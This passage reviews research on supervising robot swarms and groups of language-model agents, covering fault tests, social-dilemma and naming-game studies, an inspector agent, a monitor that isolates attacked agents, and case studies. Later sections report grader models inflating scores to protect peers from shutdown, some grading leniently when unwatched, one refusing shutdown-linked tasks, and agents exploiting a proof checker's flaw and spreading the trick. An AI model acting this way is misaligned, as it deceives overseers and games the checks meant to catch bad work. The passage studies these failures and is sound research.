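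In tests with real robots, the researchers shut down individual robots by remote control, including a brain. Another member took the brain's place, and when the researchers switched on a new robot nearby, the group recruited it to fill the vacancy. In five further trials, they shut down robots without replacing them. The remaining robots carried on when wheeled robots failed, but losing a drone did more damage because some of the wheeled robots below it in the hierarchy lost contact with the group. So the robots were not fully interchangeable, although they all ran the same program.

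The largest fault tests used 65 simulated robots, each with either a one-in-three or a two-in-three chance of failing. In all 100 trials, the working robots that weren't stuck reorganised themselves. Losses at the two-in-three rate are similar to those that NASA's designers expected for ANTS, though the simulated swarm had a single short mission.

Zhu and colleagues also simulated a common-cause failure by cutting off every robot's vision, or all communication, for up to 30 seconds. The swarm re-formed each time once the robots could see or communicate again, and it never left more than three robots behind. This is good evidence that a hierarchy can survive a brief loss of vision or communication, but it doesn't cover shared faults that persist or that leave the robots communicating wrong information.

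All the individual failures in these tests were shutdowns, which Winfield and Nembrini had found to be the most benign kind, so no test included a partly working brain. Replacing a brain also wouldn't correct bad goals, because the new brain keeps the old one's goals. The fault tests compared damaged swarms with undamaged ones but not with leaderless swarms that had the same damage, so they show that this hierarchy can recover, but not that it recovers better than a leaderless swarm would.

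### Failures without a faulty robot

These experiments covered robots that failed completely, robots whose motors failed while they kept signalling, imitated sensor and software faults, lost leaders and short blackouts. None deliberately caused an interaction failure to test whether a supervisor could stop it. *Detecting and diagnosing faults* mentions that groups of robots are vulnerable to faults "in the interaction space between agents", which suggests that researchers in the field recognise the gap.

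Zhu and colleagues also measured how long simulated swarms with no planted faults took to form a hierarchy. Every swarm of up to 125 robots finished within the time limit. About 5 per cent of trials with between 125 and 220 robots did not finish in time, rising to about 20 per cent with 220 to 250 robots. This is a mild failure, since the slow swarms might have finished eventually, but it came from the difficulty of organising the supervision itself and not from faulty robots.

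The other experiment is more encouraging because it resembles the jammed doorway. The swarm had to move down a narrowing passage. The brain combined what the robots could see, estimated the passage's width, and rearranged the robots, eventually into a line. The swarm got through in all five trials with real robots and all 50 in simulation. Replacing individual robots would not have helped, but a supervisor with a view of the whole group could change what every robot was doing. However, the designers knew the passage would narrow and had given the brain suitable formations in advance. The experiment also didn't test a leaderless swarm in the same passage, so it isn't certain that the robots would have jammed without a brain.

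## Experiments with groups of language-model agents that have no supervisor

In the main experiments on unsupervised groups of LLM agents, researchers gave each agent a simple aim and measured what the group did. They did not introduce faults into any of the agents, whereas researchers who tested robot swarms mostly did so to see how the other robots coped. The LLM results show what a supervisor would have to deal with when no agent is faulty.

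### Competing for limited capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) give agents a problem much like choosing between two roads. In each round, every agent decides, without talking to the others, whether to request one unit of a resource such as electricity or computing time. If the requests exceed a fixed capacity, the system overloads.

An agent gains a point if it requests when there is room or holds back during an overload, and otherwise loses a point. It knows the number of agents, the capacity and the total number of requests in recent rounds, typically the last five to ten.

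Suppose four agents share two units. An agent does best by requesting a unit if at most one of the others does, and by holding back if all three others request one. If exactly two others request a unit, the agent loses a point either way, because requesting would cause an overload and holding back counts as a wasted chance, so the scoring gives it no incentive to avoid the overload.

This scoring rule makes overloads likely even when the agents play well. If all four agents request at random about 65 per cent of the time, requesting and not requesting score the same on average, so no agent has a reason to change. The system then overloads in about 57 per cent of rounds.

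Mori and Johnson compared the LLM agents with a baseline of agents that request at random, at a rate that makes average demand equal to capacity. With four agents and two units, random requests exceed capacity in 31 per cent of rounds. Requests from smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) exceeded it in 54 per cent, and those from larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5 per cent. The smaller models were therefore close to what the scoring rule encourages, and much of their gap from the baseline may not be due to poor reasoning.

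The evidence that larger models do worse is weak. The researchers acknowledge that personality prompts and other settings also varied between runs, and they give no margins of error. The 72.5 per cent figure also contradicts another of their results, if both describe the same runs. An overload takes at least three requests, so at that rate the average agent must have made a request during an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet the researchers place 19 of the 20 agents from large-model runs with four agents in a category that averages 21 per cent.

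The experiment also used only small groups. Its 154 agents were split across 43 separate runs, each with three or four agents and lasting 30 to 100 rounds.

The clearest result was that the rate of overload varied with the prompt. With three agents sharing one unit, groups told to be cautious overloaded in 25 per cent of rounds, about the same as the random baseline for that set-up. Groups told to do the opposite of the majority overloaded in 70 per cent, groups told that patterns repeat in 81 per cent, and groups told to be optimistic in 89 per cent.

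Total demand can exceed supply because agents request too often or because they request at the same moments. Mori and Johnson emphasise timing. If each of *N* agents requests with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of total demand is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

Suppose 100 agents each make a request in half of all rounds, and the system can handle 60 requests per round. If the agents choose independently, they overload the system in about 2 per cent of rounds. A correlation of 0.1 between agents' choices raises that to roughly 25 per cent, even though each agent still makes requests at the same rate.

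However, in the runs where all three agents had the same personality, their choices were only weakly correlated. Frequent requests are enough to explain most of those overloads, because three independent agents that each request 80 per cent of the time will overload a single unit in about 90 per cent of rounds.

Some agents requested too rarely. The researchers sorted the 154 agents into three behavioural categories, which they call tribes, though the agents never communicated and the researchers chose the number of categories. The 38 agents in the most cautious category requested a unit in only a fifth of rounds. Their longest stretches without a unit averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them got nothing in 100 rounds. A supervisor watching only total load would miss this, because an agent adds nothing to the load when it doesn't request.

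### Social dilemmas with hundreds of agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups by having each model write its strategy in advance. The model described the strategy in English, then turned it into a short program. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and half asked for a selfish one.

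Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote programs to play three games, with 512 strategies of each kind per game. The programs then played 20 rounds in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256, cooperating or defecting in each round. They were given the number of others that had cooperated but not which ones.

- In the public goods game, an agent keeps a point or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group.
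- In the collective risk game, an agent keeps a point or pays it towards preventing a disaster. If at least half the agents pay, everyone receives 2 points.
- In the common pool game, agents harvest a stock that regrows, and a defector takes twice as much as a cooperator.

The public goods game has the same structure as the shared-cost model. A contributor gets back half a point in a group of four but only 0.03 points in a group of 64, so part of any effect of group size comes from the game's rules rather than from the language models.

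In the common pool game, the stock recovers completely each round if everyone cooperates. If half the agents defect, it falls to about 63 per cent of its full level after one round, 42 after two and 29 after three. If everyone defects in the first round, the stock is used up and cannot regrow.

Willis and colleagues scored each group on a scale from the lowest to the highest total possible in the game. In the common pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of attitudes. In groups of 64 they scored only about 50 per cent, even when every strategy came from a prompt asking for a collective attitude.

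In the public goods game, groups of selfish GPT strategies came close to the lowest possible score. One representative program, for example, defects in the first round and permanently stops cooperating if fewer than half the others cooperate in two consecutive rounds. This is a sensible defence against exploitation, but a group made up entirely of copies of the program defects in the first two rounds, and therefore in all 20. Running many copies together reveals this problem immediately, while a test against cooperative partners might miss it.

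The researchers also simulated 512 users who could change their agent's model and attitude. After playing four games, each user compared scores with a randomly chosen user and sometimes copied that user's choices. The chance of copying was 50 per cent if their scores were equal, and rose only to 55 per cent if the other user had scored 0.2 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Each simulation ran for 2,000 generations, and the table gives averages over the last 100.

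| Game | Group score, groups of 4 | Group score, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The 23 per cent for collective risk is about what a group of 64 would score if no agent ever contributed. A group can score lower still if many agents contribute, but not quite enough of them to prevent the disaster.

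Cooperation survived better in small groups partly because of chance. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four contains only collective users. Such groups can do very well, which encourages others to copy them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of collective users. Larger groups still had worse outcomes when the researchers varied the number of games and the strength of copying.

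A supervisor that replaced low-scoring agents with copies of high-scoring ones would put similar pressure on the group, but Willis and colleagues didn't test supervision.

### Conventions that no agent chose

In these games, the harm shows up in the scores, but a group can also drift towards an outcome nobody intended while its scores improve. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studies this using a naming game. Randomly paired agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five encounters, and its prompt describes a two-player game and doesn't mention a larger group.

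The researchers tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using copies of a single model in each group. In groups of 24, the agents settled on one letter, and they did so within about 15 rounds for every model except Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even with models whose individual agents had no measurable preference at the start. The researchers traced the cause in Llama 3.1 by giving it only two letters, Q and M. Its first choice was M in 50.8 per cent of tests, which is consistent with no preference. Agents then nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched from one that hadn't.

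The difference appeared after two failures in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This small asymmetry made M more common, which led to more matches on M and made it more common still. Testing one agent with no history would not reveal the preference, because it appears only after certain histories.

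Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already settled on a letter and added committed agents, which always played the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest depended on the model and the group's original letter, and ranged from 2 per cent (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

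A supervisor could easily spot a committed agent because it never adapts, but the supervisor would have to act before the group changed letters. After that, the other agents would remember only the new letter, so removing the committed agents probably wouldn't bring back the old one. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents, so a supervisor would have had no committed agents to remove.

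### How the outcome changes with group size

Some of the same researchers examined group size more systematically in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They used eleven pairs of words, such as "short" and "tall", and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. An agent that remembers up to five encounters can have 1,365 different histories. For each history, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word, then used these probabilities to simulate groups instead of calling the model each time. They report that the simulations closely matched direct runs of the models, but the results for very large groups depend on the recorded probabilities.

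In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where individuals had none. For example, individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Larger groups were generally more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of groups settling on "African" rose from 63 per cent in the smallest groups shown to 72, 98 and 100 per cent as the groups grew. A few lucky early matches can decide the result in a small group, but chance matters less as groups grow, so the models' slight tendencies prevail. Macy and Evtushenko's threshold cascades also became more predictable in larger groups.

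The group size at which the winner became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama groups sometimes failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more". The words are only labels in a matching game, so a group's choice of "African" is weak evidence about how its agents would treat people.

### Are the models repeating published experiments?

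Language models are trained on text that includes research papers, and the naming game is well known. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may be reproducing published results. They asked 14 models about the set-up, ten times each. Most models correctly described it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. The models were less reliable at predicting that the choices would converge, though many did predict it.

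Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code reduces an agent's list of options to the last matching word, which makes repetition trivial. They doubt that disguising the words would help, because a model could still recognise the structure of the game. A better test would use a game that no model has encountered, but it is hard to devise one that is still relevant to human behaviour.

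The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They accept that contamination is a real concern, and report that in informal tests of another famous game, most models gave published work as the basis for their choices. But the models they questioned about the naming game all treated it as having a single opponent. Repeating the first successful word forever is good advice against one opponent, but in a group it would prevent agreement, because different pairs would settle on different words.

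Flint Ashery and colleagues add that agents following a memorised script towards agreement would not give up an established word when a minority opposed it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because experiments on committed minorities had already been published and the models could have memorised those too. Even without remembering them, an agent that only knows to switch words after a failure could be won over by a minority. The paper's evidence about bias is stronger, because the standard theory gives every letter an equal chance. Recalling that theory wouldn't explain why particular letters win or why the winners differ between models.

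Recall could therefore plausibly explain the groups' agreement, but it doesn't explain well what they agree on. The same objection applies to the other studies because their games are also famous, and Willis and colleagues named the public goods game in the prompt. A model could have reproduced a standard strategy from its training data, but the group scores came from running the programs against each other, so the model couldn't have produced them by recall alone.

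For safety, whether the behaviour recurs matters more than where it comes from. Agents that overload a power supply because they remember a strategy from a textbook do the same damage as agents that work out the strategy themselves. But if the behaviour depends on recognising a famous game, it may not appear in ordinary work that doesn't resemble the game.

### What carries over to deployed agents

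The prompts gave the agents a narrow aim, such as maximising their own points, whereas deployed agents usually have a job to do and no table of payoffs. Small changes in wording also affected the results. In the common pool game, when asked for a "collective" strategy, all three models wrote programs closer to their selfish ones than to those they wrote for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial" strategies. The percentages in these studies therefore depend on the prompts as well as the models.

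Anonymity also limits the results, because an agent that sees only the number of defectors can't reward or avoid particular agents. This is realistic for Willis and colleagues' example of many people's assistants sharing an online service, but less so for a company's own swarm, where a manager can keep a record for each member or, as in another experiment, change who observes whom. The results may be too pessimistic for such a swarm.

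Communication would also change the games. For example, three agents sharing one unit could agree to take turns and never overload it. But Mori and Johnson describe an earlier experiment in which 20 agents could talk to one another, and demand still hovered slightly above capacity. Agents can also use communication to share a harmful plan, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

### Where the results agree and differ

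All four studies found group outcomes that testing a single agent could miss, but the effect of group size varied. Larger groups generally did worse in the social dilemmas. In the naming game, they were mostly more predictable, which is harmful only if the outcome they favour is harmful. The capacity experiments used at most four agents together, so they can't resolve this difference.

No model was safest in every game. Gemini's strategies did best in the public goods game but failed in large groups in the common pool game, where Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well. In the naming game, individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial tendency when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his".

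## Experiments in which one agent supervises others

Nobody supervised the agents in those games. Researchers who test supervision among LLM agents usually plant a fault in one or more of them and measure how much of the damage another agent can prevent or undo. This keeps the test clean, because the researchers know which agent is at fault, but it shows little about groups that go wrong while every member works as intended. Tests of such groups appear to be much rarer.

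### Planting errors in one agent

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, ran an early test with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current models. In each of six existing systems of two to five agents, they spoiled one agent's work without the others knowing. They usually chose the agent that wrote the code or the answer.

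The researchers introduced errors in two ways. In one, a language model rewrote an agent's instructions so that it kept doing its job but added mistakes that were hard to notice. In the other, the agent worked normally and a program altered its messages on their way to the other agents. By default, the program put errors in a fifth of the lines or sentences of every message. The tasks were short: 164 programming problems, 50 trick questions in arithmetic, 100 sentences to translate and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers.

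The systems had three kinds of structure. In a linear system, each agent hands its work to the next, as when an analyst briefs a coder and the coder passes a program to a tester. In a flat system, all the agents talk to one another. A hierarchical system has a higher-level agent above others that discuss the task among themselves. The planted errors reduced performance by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical systems, 10.5 per cent in flat ones and 23.7 per cent in linear ones.

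Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of the same answer. In one of the hierarchical systems, two debaters tackle each question and a judge decides between them, so the judge can compare a faulty debater's answer with a sound one. The tester at the end of a line receives a single program and has nothing to compare it with. Much of the hierarchy's advantage may therefore come from duplicated work rather than authority, and the experiment can't separate the two.

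The exact figures are also uncertain. The researchers tested only two systems for each structure, and one linear and one flat system did only the programming task, where errors did by far the most damage. This may have widened the gap, depending on how the researchers weighted their averages. In their conclusion, they also report larger drops for the hierarchy, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two kinds of error, without explaining why these differ from the 5.5 per cent.

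In the main tests, the faulty agent always ranked below the judge. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues corrupted the agents that hand out work in one flat and one linear system, which did more harm than corrupting the agents that carry it out. In the linear system, for example, the programming score was 26.8 out of 100 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. The agents that received bad instructions tended to follow them because that was their job.

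Planted errors sometimes improved the results. When an obvious mistake prompted another agent to demand a correction, the rewrite could also fix an older mistake that nobody had noticed. In three systems, performance rose when the share of corrupted lines in a message went from 40 to 60 per cent. A few plausible errors are therefore a harder test of supervision than many glaring ones.

Agents also trusted what they read too readily. In all six systems, a comment in the code saying that the bug was already fixed could lead agents to accept a faulty program. One linear system also ran its programs through a compiler, and syntax errors had very little effect on it. A supervisor that tests the work is harder to mislead than one that reads a description of it, though a compiler doesn't check whether a program does what the user wanted.

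### An inspector and a right to object

Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies. They told every agent that it could challenge the work it received, a simple form of peer policing. They also added an inspector, a separate agent that intercepted every message, looked for errors and corrected them. The table shows the programming scores for a linear system with an analyst, a coder and a tester.

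| Condition | No remedy | Right to object | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Coder with rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The best-known result of the study, a recovery of "up to 96.4%", comes from the middle row. The faulty coder lowered the group's performance by 32.9 points, and the two remedies together restored 31.7 of them. The figure is therefore a share of lost performance, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of errors. The inspector alone restored about 95 per cent of the loss from the faulty coder and 76 per cent of the loss from altered messages. The right to object restored more of the loss from altered messages than the inspector did.

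In the top row, where no errors were planted, the group still failed nearly a quarter of the problems, and the inspector improved the group's score by only 0.2 points. The inspector could repair mistakes deliberately added to work the group could otherwise do, but it barely helped with the mistakes the group made on its own. One would expect this if the inspector and the workers share blind spots, as in the earlier calculation of common-cause failures. The remaining problems may also have been too hard for any agent of that generation.

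The inspector corrected the faulty coder's messages for as long as the task lasted and never removed any agent. This works for a short program but could become expensive over weeks of work. The tests had only one faulty agent at a time, so they don't show what happens when several go wrong together.

### Cutting suspects off

A supervisor that can't correct every message might still stop bad ones from spreading. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that looks for compromised agents after each round of conversation and isolates any it finds.

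The monitor first converts each agent's messages into numbers that represent their meaning, and records who sent what to whom. A graph neural network, a program that classifies each point in a network using data about that point and its neighbours, then estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised. The monitor blocks all messages from the suspected agents, but they can still receive messages.

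The researchers compromised agents by instructing them to spread wrong answers, planting false information in their memories or attacking them through their tools. They trained the monitor on conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers, then measured the share of all agents that gave wrong or malicious answers.

The monitor could greatly slow the spread. In one set of tests, agents based on the model DeepSeek-V3 answered general-knowledge questions in a star-shaped network. About 25 per cent of the answers were bad at the start, including ordinary mistakes. After three rounds, the share had risen to 74 per cent without the monitor and 29 per cent with it.

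The monitor also worked in groups much larger than the eight agents it had trained on. With 65 agents, the share of bad answers after three rounds was 50.8 per cent without the monitor and 11.5 per cent with it. With 80 agents, the figures were 22.8 and 2.2 per cent. In terms of the epidemic model, cutting links reduces the rate at which affected agents pass on their state, so the monitor can contain an outbreak without curing or replacing any agents.

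The monitor performed worst against attacks through tools. Groups based on Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with it than without it in all four network layouts. In a chain, for example, the share of bad behaviour was 29.2 per cent with the monitor and 20.8 per cent without. This suggests that isolating agents may do harm.

Wang and colleagues report that the monitor's accuracy in recognising attackers was mostly above 75 per cent for attacks on memory, and above 80 per cent in groups whose agents played different roles. Their main results don't include a separate false-alarm rate, which a supervisor would need before deciding which agents to silence. Accuracy can be a poor guide because, in a group of eight with one attacker, a monitor that suspected nobody would classify seven agents correctly and so be 87.5 per cent accurate.

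Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor acts only after some agents have succumbed to an attack. It was also trained to recognise attacked agents, so there is no reason to expect it to react to a failure that arises from how agents interact.

### Weak checking in ordinary work

Planted faults show whether a supervisor can work, but not which faults occur in practice. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied the latter in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, using records of ordinary runs. An early version covered seven frameworks and more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. The collection has since grown to over 1,600 traces, each recording one run. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 kinds.

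Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that between 41 and 87 per cent of runs failed, depending on the framework. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a breakdown that attributes about 42 per cent of the failures to the system's specification and design, and 37 per cent to misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions. The remaining 21 per cent or so involved problems with checking the work and deciding when to stop.

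*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same classification and gives a finer breakdown of failures, which it reports as coming from its own agents. Incorrect checks make up 9.1 per cent of failures, missing or incomplete checks 8.2 per cent and stopping too early 6.2 per cent. The first two categories, which are weak checking in the strict sense, together account for about one failure in six.

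A better checker could prevent more than one failure in six, because a good final check could also catch mistakes that began with a badly defined role, and some runs contain several failures. Meiklejohn reports that adding a check against the overall objective brought an improvement of 15.6 per cent. That is useful, but with failure rates this high, many failures would remain.

The categories don't show how many of these were interaction failures, because they don't separate those from individual faults. Misalignment between agents comes closest, but it includes agents that stray from their assigned task, which is an individual fault. Some failures under specification and design may involve agents that did exactly what they were told. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an engineer also can't predict from a system's design which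 of the 14 kinds of failure it will have.

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an interaction failure in office work. Two agents prepare figures for the same report, one assuming that the financial year ends in December and the other that it ends in March. Each set of figures is correct under its own assumption, but the agent that combines them can't detect the conflict.

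Their company, Isotopes AI, sells a system of more than 50 agents that tries to prevent such problems. A planning agent writes the criteria for success before work starts, and a person approves the plan. Critics then check the plan, the code and the results, and any critic can send the work back. The critics use models from different companies than the agents they check, to make shared blind spots less likely.

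In one task the system had to match nine invoices against a company's accounts. A critic sent the three batches of invoices back four, two and two times because the agents had failed to extract invoice numbers, dates and amounts. The system eventually matched eight invoices and correctly identified the ninth as awaiting payment. Missing fields are easy to check for, but a critic would find it harder to judge whether an analysis was sensible.

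Vijayaraghavan and colleagues claim that the system intercepts over 90 per cent of errors before a user sees them, with an overhead of 38.6 per cent. They report evaluating it on 522 working sessions. This is a company's account of its own product, and the interception rate depends on how the company counts errors that every critic missed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that superficial monitoring can make an unreliable system look trustworthy. It recommends checking the evidence, preserving disagreements between agents and having people review high-risk work.

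### Graders that protect the agents they grade

An inspector is useful only if it reports what it finds. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested what models do when an accurate report would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight models tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect the other model without being told to.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tests a "critic" model that grades 20 answers from another agent, its peer. If the score falls below a threshold, the company retires the peer. The researchers chose answers that deserve to fail, so the critic can save the peer only by inflating the score. In a second scenario, the critic grades a year of poor financial results, and an accurate grade also leads to shutdown.

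The critic learns how well it and its peer have worked together from a file, its instructions or a summary in its memory. This record includes a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Critics protected even uncooperative peers, but they protected trusted ones more.

The following published rates do not measure how often a manager would falsify a performance review. Potter and colleagues report rates of "up to 99%", but this covers every kind of protective behaviour they measured. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, an article in *Fortune*, gives 99.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash with a trusted peer and up to 97 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Both figures come from scenarios in which the model controlled more than a grade.

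Kahn also reports that some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching and leniently when they didn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to carry out tasks that would shut a peer down, and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal holds up the work but alerts the person in charge, whereas an inflated score hides the problem.

The scenario itself may produce the behaviour. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers examined earlier experiments in which models resisted their own shutdown, and found that the behaviour came largely from prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal. It almost disappeared without them. Dawn Song, who led the peer study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such wording. That answers the objection about wording, but the scenarios are still artificial, because in every one the work is failing and the penalty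 is automatic. Song's team doesn't know what causes the behaviour. Possibilities include role-playing and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training.

The replication tested five of the models, with 50 runs per condition, and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash, they also got different results from those they had published. The provider may have changed the model in the meantime. If so, a supervisor that passes an honesty test would need retesting after each update.

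The replicators also swapped the peer for a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Four models were about as lenient towards the person as towards the AI agent, so loyalty among machines is an unlikely explanation. A general reluctance to give grades that cause harm is more plausible. Either way, a supervisor may overlook faults in the members it was meant to replace.

The effect of trust is a problem for a long-lived hierarchy, because its managers and workers build up a shared history. Using another company's model as the grader may not help, since the eight models came from six companies and all showed some protective behaviour. A designer could instead hide from the grader what a low score leads to, or use simple measurements where they exist, as with the parcel counter in the warehouse. Hiding the consequences would need its own test, because a capable model might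 guess them.

### Changing who sees whom

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested a remedy for problems in groups that have no faulty member. Ten copies of a small Qwen 2.5 language model played six games of 20 rounds each. By default, each agent knew only its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round, such as whether a bar had been overcrowded.

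A "manager" could add up to 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions, but it couldn't replace agents or change their rewards. The researchers set the links after the first round according to a fixed design and didn't change them afterwards, so the manager was not an LLM agent that watched the group and reacted to it.

The table shows each group's total score, with later rounds counting slightly less than earlier ones. In the guessing game, a score closer to zero is better.

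| Game | What the group needs | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown option | Agents to try an option that may pay more | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Guessing | Guesses that add up to a hidden number | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Joint hunt | All ten agents to join the hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 |
| Public goods | Agents to contribute, though keeping tokens pays each one more | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Public goods with a threshold | Contributions that reach a hidden total | 3,628 | 2,793 |
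| Crowded bar | No more than six of the ten agents to attend | 192 | 125 |

More visibility helped in the first two games, where copying a successful agent is good for everyone. It made no reliable difference in the joint hunt, and it lowered welfare in the last three games, where what benefits one agent can harm the group.

The damage is clearest in the public goods game. Each agent has 20 tokens a round, and every token it contributes returns half a token to itself and five to the group as a whole. A group that contributed everything would score about 12,830, and one that contributed nothing about 2,566. Judging by the actual scores, agents contributed roughly 66 per cent of their tokens when they saw only the group's total, and 29 per cent when they could all see one another. Agents that saw low contributions tended to lower their own.

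In the crowded bar game, the group did slightly worse with full visibility than if all ten agents had stayed at home every time, which would have scored about 128.

In the threshold game, scores fell, recovered almost completely at 70 links and then dropped to their lowest level at 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that visibility spreads free-riding but also helps agents coordinate to reach the threshold. A manager adding a few links at a time could easily misread this pattern.

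Ilami and Heydari also compared four arrangements of 40 links. In the three games where visibility did harm, the worst arrangement was a "barbell", two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge. Its scores were 13 to 33 per cent below those of the best arrangement, perhaps because bad habits became entrenched within each cluster. They had reason to expect the opposite, since clusters can protect cooperation in evolutionary models of human groups. The result matters for hierarchies because they often divide workers into teams whose members mostly see one another, but ten agents are too few to settle whether such clusters do harm.

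The evidence comes from one small model, with 12 runs for each setting. The researchers adjusted the games beforehand so that information could affect the results. With three games of each type, even a perfect split between the types would occur by chance one time in 20. The drop in the public goods game is large enough to take seriously, but another model might copy generosity instead of free-riding.

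Even so, this is direct evidence that changing a rule for the whole group can affect its welfare. The manager has to know what kind of situation the group is in, because the same links that help agents share a discovery can also spread free-riding. Huang and colleagues' agents could challenge bad work only because they saw it, so an operator who hides members' actions to discourage free-riding may also make faulty members harder to catch. None of these experiments tested a group with both free-riding and faulty members.

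## Case studies of large agent swarms on long tasks

In 2026, Google DeepMind was studying how 100 agents worked together on mathematics when some of them began to cheat and the others came under pressure to join in. In long, open-ended runs like this one, researchers leave the agents largely to themselves, and problems arise that nobody thought to introduce deliberately. But researchers seldom have a matching swarm with one safeguard added or removed for comparison, so it is hard to tell what would have prevented the problems.

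### A false proof in the shared library

DeepMind published the run in September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. All the agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The conjectures ranged from simple problems to unsolved ones, according to Clark (2026) in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*.

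The agents could post on a public board, send one another private messages and read a shared library. Whenever the checking program accepted a proof, the platform copied it into the library and closed that conjecture to everyone else. The agents' instructions prohibited any attempt to bypass the checker, with zero credit as the penalty, but only the checker itself enforced this rule.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm that proved 37 conjectures honestly in its first 57 minutes. Then an agent named prover-theta got stuck and found a flaw in the checker that let it pass off a trivially true statement as the conjecture. The agent saved the trick in its memory as a breakthrough to keep for future runs. Over the next 27 minutes, the swarm claimed all 34 remaining conjectures with false proofs.

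The method for getting false proofs past the checker spread mostly through the library. Agents looking there for good techniques found false proofs that the checker had accepted, worked out how they had passed, and copied the method into their own notes. Later, agents also shared it in private messages. Removing prover-theta after its first false proof would not have helped, because the proof would have stayed in the library, as in the shared-store case of the spread model. A replacement that inherited prover-theta's memory would have known the method from the start.

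Nine of the 100 agents used the trick without hesitation, and five more refused at first and then gave in. Another 24 objected to the cheating, and 62 never noticed it and kept working on real proofs until there were no conjectures left. The cheating rate was 14 per cent across the whole swarm, but 37 per cent among the 38 agents that knew about the trick.

Some agents cheated because the threat of a penalty looked empty. One wrote that it "now appears to be a bluff" after seeing false proofs pass unpenalized. Others gave up on honest proofs after a cheating agent claimed the conjecture before they could finish. A believable penalty might have deterred the agents that suspected a bluff. The others were reacting to the rule that closed each conjecture after the first submission, which would have put slow, honest work at a disadvantage even if they had fully believed the threat.

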